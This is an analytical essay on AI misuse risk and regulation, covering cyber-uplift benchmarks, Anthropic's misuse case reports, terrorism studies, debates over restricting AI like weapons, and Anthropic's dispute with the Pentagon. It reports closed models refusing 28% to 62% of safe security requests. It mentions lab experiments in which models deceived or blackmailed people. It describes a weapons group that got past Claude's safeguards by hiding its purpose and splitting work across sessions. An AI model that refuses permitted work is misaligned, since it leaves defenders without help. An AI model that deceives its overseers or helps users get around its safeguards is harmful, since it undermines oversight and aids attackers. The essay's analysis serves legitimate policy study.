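A model can do much more of the work in a cyberattack than in a biological attack, because a cyberattack takes place entirely on computers. The model's work is also easier to test, since an exploit (a program that uses a flaw to do something unauthorised) either works or doesn't.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could exploit previously unknown flaws across major operating systems and web browsers. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in some cases engineers with no security background obtained working exploits overnight. This is a very strong form of uplift, since few such people could have written those exploits without help, however long they had. But they were still engineers, and an exploit is only one part of an attack.

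Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, but OpenAI soon released GPT-5.5, which had comparable or slightly better cyber abilities, to a much wider public. After that, the marginal risk of releasing Mythos Preview depended largely on how well GPT-5.5's safeguards worked.

Saebo and colleagues tested ten models on 430 tasks built around known flaws, most of them in real software. In separate stages of each task, the model explained a flaw, wrote a proof of concept (a small demonstration that the flaw is real) and wrote an exploit. The researchers counted explanations as safe and exploits as risky. A proof of concept could be either, because a maintainer needs one to check a repair and an attacker can build on it. Three security experts scored each proof of concept from 1 to 4 by how close it was to something an attacker could use.

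To check these scores, Saebo and colleagues asked two open-weight models to write exploits with and without a proof of concept to start from. With a proof of concept that the experts had scored 4, the first model's successes rose from 15 to 26 out of 27, and the second's from 21 to 26. With one scored 3, they rose from 14 to 17 and from 11 to 18, out of 24. This small test measured uplift with a model in the attacker's place, and it suggests that the scores are meaningful. However, the scoring is hard even for specialists. Two experts gave the same proof of concept the same score only about half the time, although they agreed 82% of the time on whether it was safe or risky.

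Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. The three open-weight models rarely refused anything and succeeded at 59% to 64% of the risky requests that Saebo and colleagues could check. Their success rates were the highest partly because they refused less often, so the results do not show that they are more skilled than the closed models. Still, they would have given an attacker more help in these tests. Overcautious refusals also hurt defenders. When Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was responding to a break-in in July 2026, leading closed models refused to help and it turned to open-weight ones.

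Researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to the technology site Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. It also found that the share of flaws attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%.

If the share of published flaws that are exploited held steady at 1.4% while the total doubled, the number of exploited flaws also doubled, from at most about 700 to about 1,400. The steady share is still evidence against the idea that attackers can now turn almost any published flaw into a break-in, because the share would then have risen. But it doesn't measure how much damage each exploited flaw caused, and it leaves out flaws that attackers have found and kept to themselves.

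Most flaws are recorded because someone reported them, so the surge mainly reflects people looking for things to fix. Finding a flaw protects nobody until a maintainer writes a fix and users install it. In Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to *Infosecurity Magazine*'s *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). AI has clearly increased the number of known flaws. Whether defenders or attackers gain more from this depends on how quickly people can fix them, and so far the fixes are lagging.

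Anthropic's September report has more direct evidence on attackers. A Russian espionage group set up AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and to rebuild it until they no longer did. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment, broke into a series of companies. In one theft, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

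Anthropic's cases support the claim that AI has made attacks much faster and less laborious. This is somewhat narrower than Anthropic's own conclusion that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The Russian group appears to be one that Western security firms already knew well, and ShinyHunters had carried out large thefts before. Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it, and looks at the speed, scale and depth of each operation. But it never saw the same attackers work without AI, so its statements about uplift are informed estimates.

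### The weapons programme in Yemen

Six of the cases in Anthropic's report involve conventional weapons. Three come from China, two from Russia and one from northern Yemen, where a group was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of other missile designs.

According to Anthropic, the group used Claude Code, its programming agent, in place of human software engineers. The agent wrote and tested software for steering and stabilising a flying vehicle. The group ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests. The group got others through by hiding the software's purpose and dividing the work among many sessions so that no single session revealed it.

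The model therefore replaced a particular kind of skilled labour but did not supply the hardware. Anthropic notes that the people in its weapons-development cases already had the equipment and knew how to work with it. Of the possible roles for AI in an attack, Claude's was closer to that of a designer than that of a weapon.

The results are much less clear. The group test-fired a guided rocket, and the test seems to have failed, because within hours its members asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon, but it could see only part of the programme. The group had already built a simulation toolkit that runs without Claude, so the work may have continued after Anthropic banned the accounts. No one outside the group knows whether it could have hired engineers instead, or how much longer the work would have taken without Claude.

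In *Using AI for Weapons Development*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) expects more cases like this and comments that AI spreads expertise, which is usually good but sometimes isn't. One of his readers, Clive Robinson, objected that using a phone to guide a drone or rocket is a project for second-year undergraduates and that free software for it already exists. His point that the work can be done without AI has some force for basic flight control, but it is less convincing for a rocket that homes in on a target. A group that could easily have done the work itself would also have had little reason to put up with so many refusals.

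*Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), which Anthropic published alongside the report, provides some evidence on the baseline by comparing Anthropic's models with open-weight ones from Chinese developers. In one test, models wrote software to guide a simulated drone to a vehicle, flew the drone, studied the results and tried again. When the vehicle was parked and brightly coloured, Claude Opus 5 hit it in 80% of launches and the open-weight Kimi K3 in 15%. Over all nine settings, which included moving and camouflaged vehicles, Opus 5 hit the target in 20% of 540 launches and Kimi K3 in 1.6%. No model could reliably handle the hardest settings.

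In another test, models had to work out where people lived from a week of their social media posts. The free model, Kimi K3, did nearly as well as the best Claude model, with a typical error of 26 kilometres compared with 20. So the marginal risk of a leading model can be substantial for one harmful task and close to nothing for another, and a single figure for "the uplift from AI" would hide that difference.

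Anthropic acknowledges that simulations cannot replace tests with real hardware, where engines, sensors and radio links fail in ways the simulations don't include. Anthropic also chose the tasks and competes with the makers of the open-weight models. The ranking of the models is still informative, because they were all tested in the same randomised flight scenarios.

### Terrorist groups and predictions about them

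Much of the concern about misuse focuses on terrorists, and some of them already use language models. *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) draws on interviews with former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group that began in Nigeria, who described using AI for years. *The Handler Was the App*, by the newsletter writer dexteringram, summarises Juelich's fuller July 2026 study, based on 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram and a rival faction. In one episode, a fighter asked an AI model how to get motorcycles across an obstacle. Mechanics adjusted the motorcycles, the riders practised until they could make the jump, and the group captured a base.

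In that case, a model contributed to a real attack, though the practice may have mattered more than the advice, and an experienced motorcyclist could have given similar help. The interviews took place after the attack, and nobody can rerun it without the model. Even so, they show how a model can solve an ordinary practical problem for people who already have weapons and are willing to use them, which discussions of engineered viruses tend to miss.

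Tests suggest that language models can give a would-be terrorist useful help. Juelich reports that when investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help, all four produced viable plans for attacks. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* reports the first results of a benchmark by Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works with technology companies, in which almost a third of the models' responses gave meaningful uplift despite the safeguards. The article adds that people can probably remove the safeguards from any open-weight model, and that a developer cannot recall one after releasing it.

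An attacker with a viable plan must still obtain materials, avoid the police and go through with the attack. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* argues that many of the predicted dangers remain hypothetical and that terrorists have usually preferred tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. This is a good reason to doubt that many groups will take up advanced biology, but not to expect them to ignore chatbots, which are also cheap and easy to adapt. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. The Boko Haram interviews fit this prediction better than they fit a dramatic breakthrough or no effect.

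A group that includes Juelich has tried to make such expectations testable. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026) starts from the premise that a major attack has taken place and examines which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might have contributed to it. It presents two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack with AI may occur. Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, reports the pre-mortem's warning that companies must act now.

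Committing to predictions before an attack is useful because almost any account of its causes can seem obvious afterward. But predictions about how an attack will happen can be scored only after one occurs. A long period without an attack would not refute them or show that models had added nothing to the risk.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Of the methods used so far, only a randomised trial measures uplift directly, because it compares similar people with and without a model. However, it must use harmless substitutes for the real task, and it takes a long time. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, and by then developers had released newer models. A trial also needs tasks that a fair number of people can complete. If the chance of success is as low as 1 in 100,000, no affordable trial could detect a tripling of that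 chance, so researchers have to test individual steps and then argue about how the steps combine.

Benchmarks are quick enough to run on every new model, and they can include the free models that belong in the baseline. They are more useful for ruling out danger than for demonstrating it. A model that cannot answer basic questions about a procedure, even when skilled testers try hard to get an answer, is unlikely to guide a novice through it. A high score shows that the model has the knowledge, but not that an untrained person could extract and use it. This is why Anthropic could be confident in 2025 that its models posed little danger, and is less confident now because they score higher.

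Case reports show that people try to misuse models, what those people want and which safeguards they get past. Of these methods, only case reports provide evidence of how many attackers there are, and they can give only a minimum. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, and could choose only from misuse it had detected. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer will not appear in any developer's report unless an investigator finds the computer.

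## The argument that AI should be restricted like weapons

In March 2026 Noah Smith, who writes the economics newsletter Noahpinion, made the public-safety argument for restricting AI like a weapon in *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* Part of the essay concerns the state's monopoly on force, which is a separate argument. The part about ordinary users comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

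1. AI agents will soon let individuals cause mass harm.
2. Societies restrict tools that let individuals cause mass harm.
3. The safeguards that developers build into their own products are not enough to prevent this harm.
4. No difference between AI agents and the restricted tools justifies an exemption.
5. Governments should therefore restrict public access to AI agents.

Smith's own conclusion is less definite than this. He objects that the public is getting powerful weapons "with no licensing requirements, monitoring, or centralized control", but he doesn't say which of these he wants or how strict it should be. The argument also has a gap. The premise about restricted tools describes what societies do, but the conclusion is about what they should do, so Smith also has to assume that societies are right to restrict such tools. Almost everyone would agree about nuclear bombs, but many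 Americans would disagree about guns.

### Motive and ability

The claim that AI will let individuals cause mass harm builds on an argument by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) starts from the idea that mass killing takes both motive and ability, which one person rarely has. Someone who could make a biological weapon today is probably disciplined, with a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner may want to kill strangers but usually lacks the skill.

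There have been exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Amodei points out that even these attackers did not use a contagious disease, and thinks this was because they couldn't. He fears that a model could walk an ordinary person through the whole process over weeks or months, much as technical support helps someone repair a computer. That person would then have an expert's ability without the character and career that usually come with it.

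A hypothetical example shows how much a model that spreads dangerous skills could increase the risk. Suppose that in a country of 100 million adults, one in a million wants to kill as many people as possible, and one in 10,000 has the skill to do it with a disease. If skill and motive were unrelated, the expected number of people with both would be 100 × 1/10,000 = 0.01, and it would be lower still if skilled people were less likely than others to have the motive. If a model gave everyone the skill, the number would rise to 100, even if nobody became more violent.

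The increase from 0.01 to 100 depends on the model supplying everything the 100 people lack, including persistence. If only one in 50 would finish a long project, the number falls to two. Amodei regards a version of this point as the best objection to his argument. Violent people may not be drawn to biological attacks, which could infect the attacker, are hard to aim at particular victims and don't fit military-style fantasies. Most disturbed people may also lack the patience for months of work.

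Amodei replies that it would be unwise to rely on this, because motives change and ideological terrorists, such as the hijackers of 11 September 2001, will put in a great deal of time and effort. He says he would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he is concerned about the total risk over several years and millions of people. That is a reasonable way to think about rare events, but it makes the conclusion depend on how much ability models add. Amodei estimates that by mid-2025 they were perhaps doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. This is higher than the central estimate from the trial with 153 novices, although a doubling is within that trial's range of uncertainty.

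### Smith's angry teenager

Smith thinks Amodei's scenario doesn't go far enough. Amodei imagines a chatbot coaching a terrorist, whereas an agent might do much of the work itself. In Smith's scenario, a teenager named Eric, furious after a romantic rejection, decides that civilisation has failed. He finds a jailbreak for a coding agent, then tells the agent to design an unusually deadly virus and find a laboratory that will make it and post him a sample. Smith wrote a more detailed version of Eric's request but deleted it in case someone used it.

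The agent in this story could plausibly search for suppliers and write the emails. It could not confirm that its design worked unless someone tested it with real organisms. Someone else would also have to accept the order, fail to notice what it was, and have the equipment and practical skill to carry it out. Eric would have to stay enraged through the delays. An agent reduces the need for patience, but it can't speed up laboratory work or guarantee that the first attempt succeeds.

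These obstacles are real, but some of them are weak. When Amodei wrote, no US federal rule required companies that make genetic material to check whether an order contained part of a dangerous pathogen. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 providers filled an order that included genetic sequence from the 1918 flu virus. Such material is still far from a working weapon. The teenager scenario therefore does not convincingly predict what one person could do with an agent, but it is a good reason to worry about the companies that would receive the agent's orders.

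Smith's other examples need no laboratory. He imagines agents that crash cars by hacking them, turn industrial robots against people, or send military units false reports that they are under attack. Agents have already helped criminals and spies break into computers, so the evidence that AI gives attackers the ability they need is much stronger here than for biological attacks, which could kill millions. But Amodei considers cyberattacks much less likely to kill people, and says they certainly would not do so on the scale of a biological attack.

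### Bostrom's urn

A more general version of the worry concerns technology as a whole. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. He describes most of the balls drawn so far as white, meaning beneficial, and some as grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck.

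Nick Bostrom's main illustration in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is an imagined history in which the physicist Leo Szilard discovers that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Secrecy fails because other scientists make the same discovery. Governments can't confiscate all the glass and batteries, and a few people in every large population would use the method. Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but nobody knew that until physicists worked it out.

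According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely" unless the world moves far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't watch people closely enough to prevent nearly all serious crime, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall in global GDP of more than half lasting over a decade.

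Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The public-safety argument doesn't depend on the vulnerable world hypothesis. An attack that killed several million people would be one of the worst crimes in history and still fall far below the hypothesis's threshold of 15 per cent of today's population, or about 1.2 billion people. The public-safety argument also has a milder remedy. Gun laws don't require anyone to watch every gun owner, whereas Bostrom thinks a general defence against black balls would take constant worldwide surveillance. For biology, he suggests narrower measures as partial protection, such as background checks in some laboratories and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies.

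In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects to the urn metaphor because inventors don't draw technologies at random. He argues that technologies develop from existing ones in traceable steps, so researchers could map which lines of work lead to dangerous ones before anyone develops them. He also argues that the number of people who want to destroy civilisation isn't fixed, and that governments could reduce it by opposing totalitarian movements. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that mass destruction is becoming easier for individuals and warns against relying too much on governance.

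AI fits Ćirković's account better than Bostrom's in one respect, because developers can test a model for dangerous abilities before they release it. These tests are imperfect, but they give developers more evidence of danger in advance than Szilard had.

### Whether developers' safeguards are enough

Smith writes that the public has almost no protection apart from the safeguards AI companies have built, and that the companies admit these can fail. To show how easily someone might jailbreak a model, he quotes a passage in which Amodei describes Anthropic's models deceiving or blackmailing people in laboratory experiments. That passage is about models behaving badly on their own, not about users getting past safeguards. But Amodei says elsewhere in the essay that "all models can be jailbroken", so Smith's point still stands.

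Training a model to refuse isn't enough, so Anthropic also runs classifiers, separate programs that detect and block output related to biological weapons. Amodei describes them as highly robust. In some models they account for nearly 5% of the cost of answering requests, and no law requires companies to keep them. Amodei fears that companies will eventually remove theirs to cut costs.

He wants laws that regulate developers rather than the public. These would first require companies to disclose what they are doing about the risks, then add narrower rules as the evidence improves. He thinks it may soon be time for such rules on biological weapons. Someone can therefore accept that AI threatens mass harm and that voluntary safeguards are inadequate without concluding that ordinary people should lose access.

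Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, are even more doubtful about safeguards inside models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that the weakness is permanent because harm depends on context that the model often lacks. Someone planning a fraud might ask a model to summarise public profiles and then to write a persuasive email. Each request is innocent by itself, and a marketing department might make both. The Yemeni weapons group exploited this weakness when it divided its work among many sessions.

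Smith and his main opponents therefore agree that safeguards are inadequate. Even so, a filter that stops careless and impatient people could prevent many of the attacks that Amodei fears, since these are the people who would gain the most new ability from a model. This benefit largely disappears with open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards.

### Cars, guns and explosives

Smith raises a counterexample to his own argument. A driver can murder a crowd with a car, yet almost any adult may own one, because controlling cars like guns would devastate the economy. Keeping ordinary people away from AI agents would likewise give up enormous gains in productivity. Smith accepts this, but he suspects the real reason governments haven't regulated agents is that nobody has yet used one for a terrible attack. He compares agents to airliners, which few people saw as weapons before September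 2001.

Smith's airliner example counts against his argument, because governments kept treating airliners as civilian goods after the attacks instead of controlling them like weapons. Governments also sometimes regulate a technology before a disaster. When a reader of the essay mentioned model aircraft, a hobby that led to one of the most important weapons of this century, Smith conceded that governments had controlled drones almost from the start, probably because of concerns about nuisance and privacy.

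The benefits of cars justify not restricting them like weapons only because the harm they do is limited. Roughly 40,000 people die on American roads each year, nearly all in accidents, and the public accepts this in return for mobility. A deliberate attack with a vehicle can kill dozens. If an AI agent could help one person kill millions, its benefits would have to be far greater than those of cars to justify the same freedom.

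Cars are also far from unregulated. American law treats cars, guns and explosives differently, and the differences are more useful than the question of which of them count as weapons:

| | Owner | Item | Use | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | Dealers must run background checks; people with felony convictions may not own guns | Civilians may not buy machine guns made since 1986 | States set rules on carrying guns | Dealers record sales, but federal law forbids a national registry of most guns |
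| Cars | Most people may own one, but driving on public roads takes a licence | Manufacturers must meet safety standards | Traffic law is detailed, and nearly every state requires insurance | States register vehicles and issue plates |
| Explosives | Buyers of most explosives need a federal licence or permit | Plastic explosives must contain a chemical that detectors can find | Holders must follow storage rules | Licence and permit holders keep records and must report thefts within 24 hours |

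Even the strictest weapons controls often require permission rather than ban the weapon. Federal law lets Americans own a tank with a working main gun if the government approves the purchase and the owner registers the gun, although Smith says they cannot own one.

Gun law is probably the worst model for AI. It requires one check on the buyer and little oversight afterward. When a model runs on the developer's machines, the developer can see every request, whereas gun dealers and car manufacturers can't see every use of what they sell. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, checking the buyer is nearly useless, because that person can give copies to anyone.

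The rules for cars suit most uses of hosted models better. The public would keep access, the manufacturer would have to meet safety standards, and the authorities could trace a user who caused harm. The rules for explosives suit a few especially dangerous abilities. A vaccine researcher who showed a need for a certain kind of help might receive it under supervision, while the model refused other people. Anthropic's decision to limit access to Claude Mythos Preview was a private version of this approach. Because one model can have both kinds of ability, regulators would need to restrict functions rather than whole products. This is harder when users can get restricted help by combining requests that look harmless.

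### Controls outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the strategy that the public-safety argument supports. They see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, powerful but controllable by ordinary means. They argue that since models can't reliably determine how people will use their output, the main defences should be at the points where an attacker tries to use it. For fraudulent emails, these defences are spam filters, secure browsers and staff training, while for biological weapons they are checks on people who buy materials or order genetic sequences.

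They call the opposing strategy non-proliferation, which means limiting how many people and organisations can obtain powerful AI. It includes requiring licences to build or distribute models, banning open weights, and controlling exports. They think it would fail because the knowledge needed to build models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become increasingly harsh.

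They also think non-proliferation would weaken resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. If only a few models were permitted, a flaw in one would affect every product built on it, much as worms in the 2000s spread through the many computers running Windows. Fewer researchers could study the models closely. Governments that relied on keeping AI scarce would neglect other defences and be unprepared if someone stole a model's weights.

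The journalist Derek Thompson admires this account but doubts that it covers the risks. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he observes that cars "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". Kapoor and Narayanan answered in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They consider a measure more extraordinary the more it relies on predicted rather than demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedures. A licensing law for AI agents that Congress passed before any attack would have the first two features but not the third.

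The 2026 essay gives an example of lawmakers choosing a narrower rule. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill that initially would have criminalized distributing any bomb-making information online. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that societies have sometimes accepted much more government power, as the United States did when dynamite terrorism helped expand federal surveillance.

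In their update, they concede that restricting access to advanced AI might help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. They also estimate that public models are at most a few months behind the leading ones, so a restriction would give defenders only a few months. This is a good argument against relying on restrictions alone, but even a few months could be valuable to a hospital that used them to repair its systems.

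The weakness in Kapoor and Narayanan's alternative is political. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and they admit that the US federal government isn't good at this. They see its poor record as a reason to improve ordinary policymaking, but someone who expects an attack soon could reasonably see it as a reason to restrict models in the meantime.

Other critics attack the premise that AI is a normal technology. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin improving itself in a loop, producing models that can do things Narayanan and Kapoor consider impossible. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that slow adoption by institutions shows only that institutions are slow. It treats biology as the most concrete catastrophic risk, because AI only has to lower the technical barrier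 for a malicious person, and businesses' caution about adopting AI doesn't prevent that. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that an attacker doesn't have to wait for slow organisations, so they base their case about misuse on resilience.

Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about AI's abilities look doubtful. In 2025 they expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that language models had already passed the median public forecaster and were about 20% behind the best human forecasters, with parity projected by mid-2027. The trend suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor put the limits of AI too low, though parity wouldn't refute their prediction. Their policy advice depends less on such predictions, because spam filters and checks on dangerous orders are useful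 whatever models can do. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that their conclusions about resilience and decentralisation could survive its criticism.

### Attackers and defenders

The case for wide access depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given ability. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI mostly favours defenders in cybersecurity. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have found software flaws faster than any person. Defenders have used them to find and fix their own mistakes, helped by better access to the systems they test. If models refused to look for flaws, defenders would lose that help, while determined attackers would train their own models.

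This history is encouraging, but Kapoor and Narayanan recall that early computer worms caused billions of dollars in damage and that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk again. AI has already found far more flaws than have been repaired. A large software company can use a new model to fix its products within days, but a small hospital may run old software that nobody on its staff can repair. Wide access probably favours defenders in the long run, but the weakest ones could suffer badly before then.

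Attackers have a greater advantage in biology. Amodei points out that a contagious disease spreads by itself, while responders must quickly organise detection, vaccination and treatment for very large numbers of people. Better vaccines, air purification and early warning could help, but he expects much of the damage to occur before a response is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI can also improve the screening of dangerous genetic sequences, and that checks on materials work whether or not an attacker used AI.

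Their reply supports better screening, but it doesn't show that everyone needs access to a model with advanced biological skills. Every organisation with a computer network has to defend it, whereas defence against disease depends far more on a limited number of laboratories, health agencies and suppliers, which a developer could identify and approve. Restricting the most dangerous biological help would therefore hinder defenders much less than restricting help with software flaws, provided that approval was quick and didn't exclude legitimate researchers in poorer institutions.

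### What follows if only some premises hold

If AI lets individuals cause serious harm only through computers, the public-safety argument supports a head start for defenders and public money for hospitals and schools. It doesn't support shutting out the general public, which includes many of the people who have systems to protect.

If the biological danger is real but the benefits of general access are as great as Smith thinks, the argument supports regulating a few abilities like explosives and everything else like cars. Developers would have to keep their filters, and companies that make genetic material would have to screen orders. Screening would be worth requiring even if models added nothing to the danger, because it also stops attackers who don't use AI.

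If safeguards on hosted models turn out to work well, the remaining danger comes from open-weight models and from developers that drop their safeguards to save money. A law would then need to govern what developers release and how they run it, and licensing each user would add little.

If all of Smith's premises hold, governments have a strong reason to restrict access, but requiring a licence for hosted agents would not be enough. Someone like Eric could download an open-weight model instead, possibly one from another country. To stop him, governments would have to work with other countries to prevent the release of dangerous weights, because no licensing law can recall the copies people already have.

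## The comparison with nuclear weapons and the case for state control

Even if ordinary users had no access to the most capable models, the companies that built them still would. According to the argument for state control, a private company cannot have the final say over AI if AI becomes as powerful as nuclear weapons. The argument drew wide attention in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for two purposes.

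### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had a looser usage policy than ordinary customers did. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the policy allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

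In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Amodei thought autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but he objected to them mainly on the practical grounds that current models weren't reliable enough to run them. He objected to mass surveillance on principle, because the law had fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life.

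On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the Department would declare it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that one threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation, adding that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department that evening.

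The law that Hegseth cited defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. No other American company has received the designation, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, a summary of the California lawsuit. The Department argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic had no means to do this. Once Anthropic has delivered a model, it cannot alter the model, shut it down or see what the Department asks it. The limits on use were contract terms that Anthropic could not enforce technically.

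The Department also said Anthropic had demanded an "approval role" in military decisions. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Amodei, traced this claim to a meeting in December 2025 where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other control over operations.

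Anthropic sued in two courts because the Department had relied on two different statutes. In California, Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She cancelled one designation and the ban on contractors' dealings with the company. On 25 September, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that the Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department had reasonably feared Anthropic might redesign Claude so that it would not perform tasks the Department considered authorised.

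On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal in the California case was also unresolved in October.

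### Ben Thompson's argument from power

Neither court had to decide whether a private company should control a technology as powerful as nuclear weapons. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, took up that question days after the designation in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. His argument has five premises:

1. Rules matter only if someone can enforce them, so power ultimately decides who gets their way.
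2. Some technologies, such as nuclear weapons, are powerful enough to limit what the United States can do.
3. AI is on course to become that powerful, as Amodei himself predicts.
4. A company that controls such a technology and insists on deciding how others use it is building a power base that could rival the US military.
5. The United States will not tolerate an independent power of that kind.

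Thompson concludes that Anthropic has to let Congress and the President decide how its AI is used, or the government will either destroy the company or remove Amodei. He illustrates the premise about nuclear weapons by saying that the United States could bomb Iran but not North Korea, which already has the bomb.

Thompson's argument from power is mainly a prediction about what states will do. It gives Anthropic a reason to be careful, but someone could accept all of it and still think the government would be wrong to destroy Anthropic, just as one can predict that a dictator will jail a critic without approving. Thompson also believes that elected officials should make these decisions, but he presents the argument from power as independent of that belief.

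Even as a prediction, Thompson's view has exceptions. In the early nineteenth century the East India Company, a private British firm, had a larger army than Britain. Parliament regulated the company more and more tightly but took over its territories and troops only in 1858, after a rebellion in India. This supports Thompson's view of how such conflicts end, but also shows that a state may tolerate a powerful company for generations if the company is useful and mostly cooperative.

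Thompson asks readers to take literally an analogy that Amodei made about chip exports. In January, Amodei criticised the US government for moving to let Nvidia sell advanced AI chips to China, which he said was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". He was comparing help for a rival state with arming it, not calling Claude a weapon. Thompson's premise doesn't depend on the remark, since Amodei has often predicted that AI will become enormously powerful. But Thompson concedes that current models obviously don't rival the US military. His argument is therefore about a company that might exist in future, and is much weaker as a defence of what the government did to Anthropic in February.

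Thompson's support for open-weight models is also hard to reconcile with the comparison to nuclear weapons. He argues that if all AI were closed, its owners would have unimaginable power, and that the best defence against AI is more AI. Few people would recommend making nuclear weapons safer by distributing them widely. If wide distribution does make AI safe, competition may prevent any one company from becoming an independent power, and the government has less need to subordinate Anthropic.

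### The versions of Smith, Luckey and Aschenbrenner

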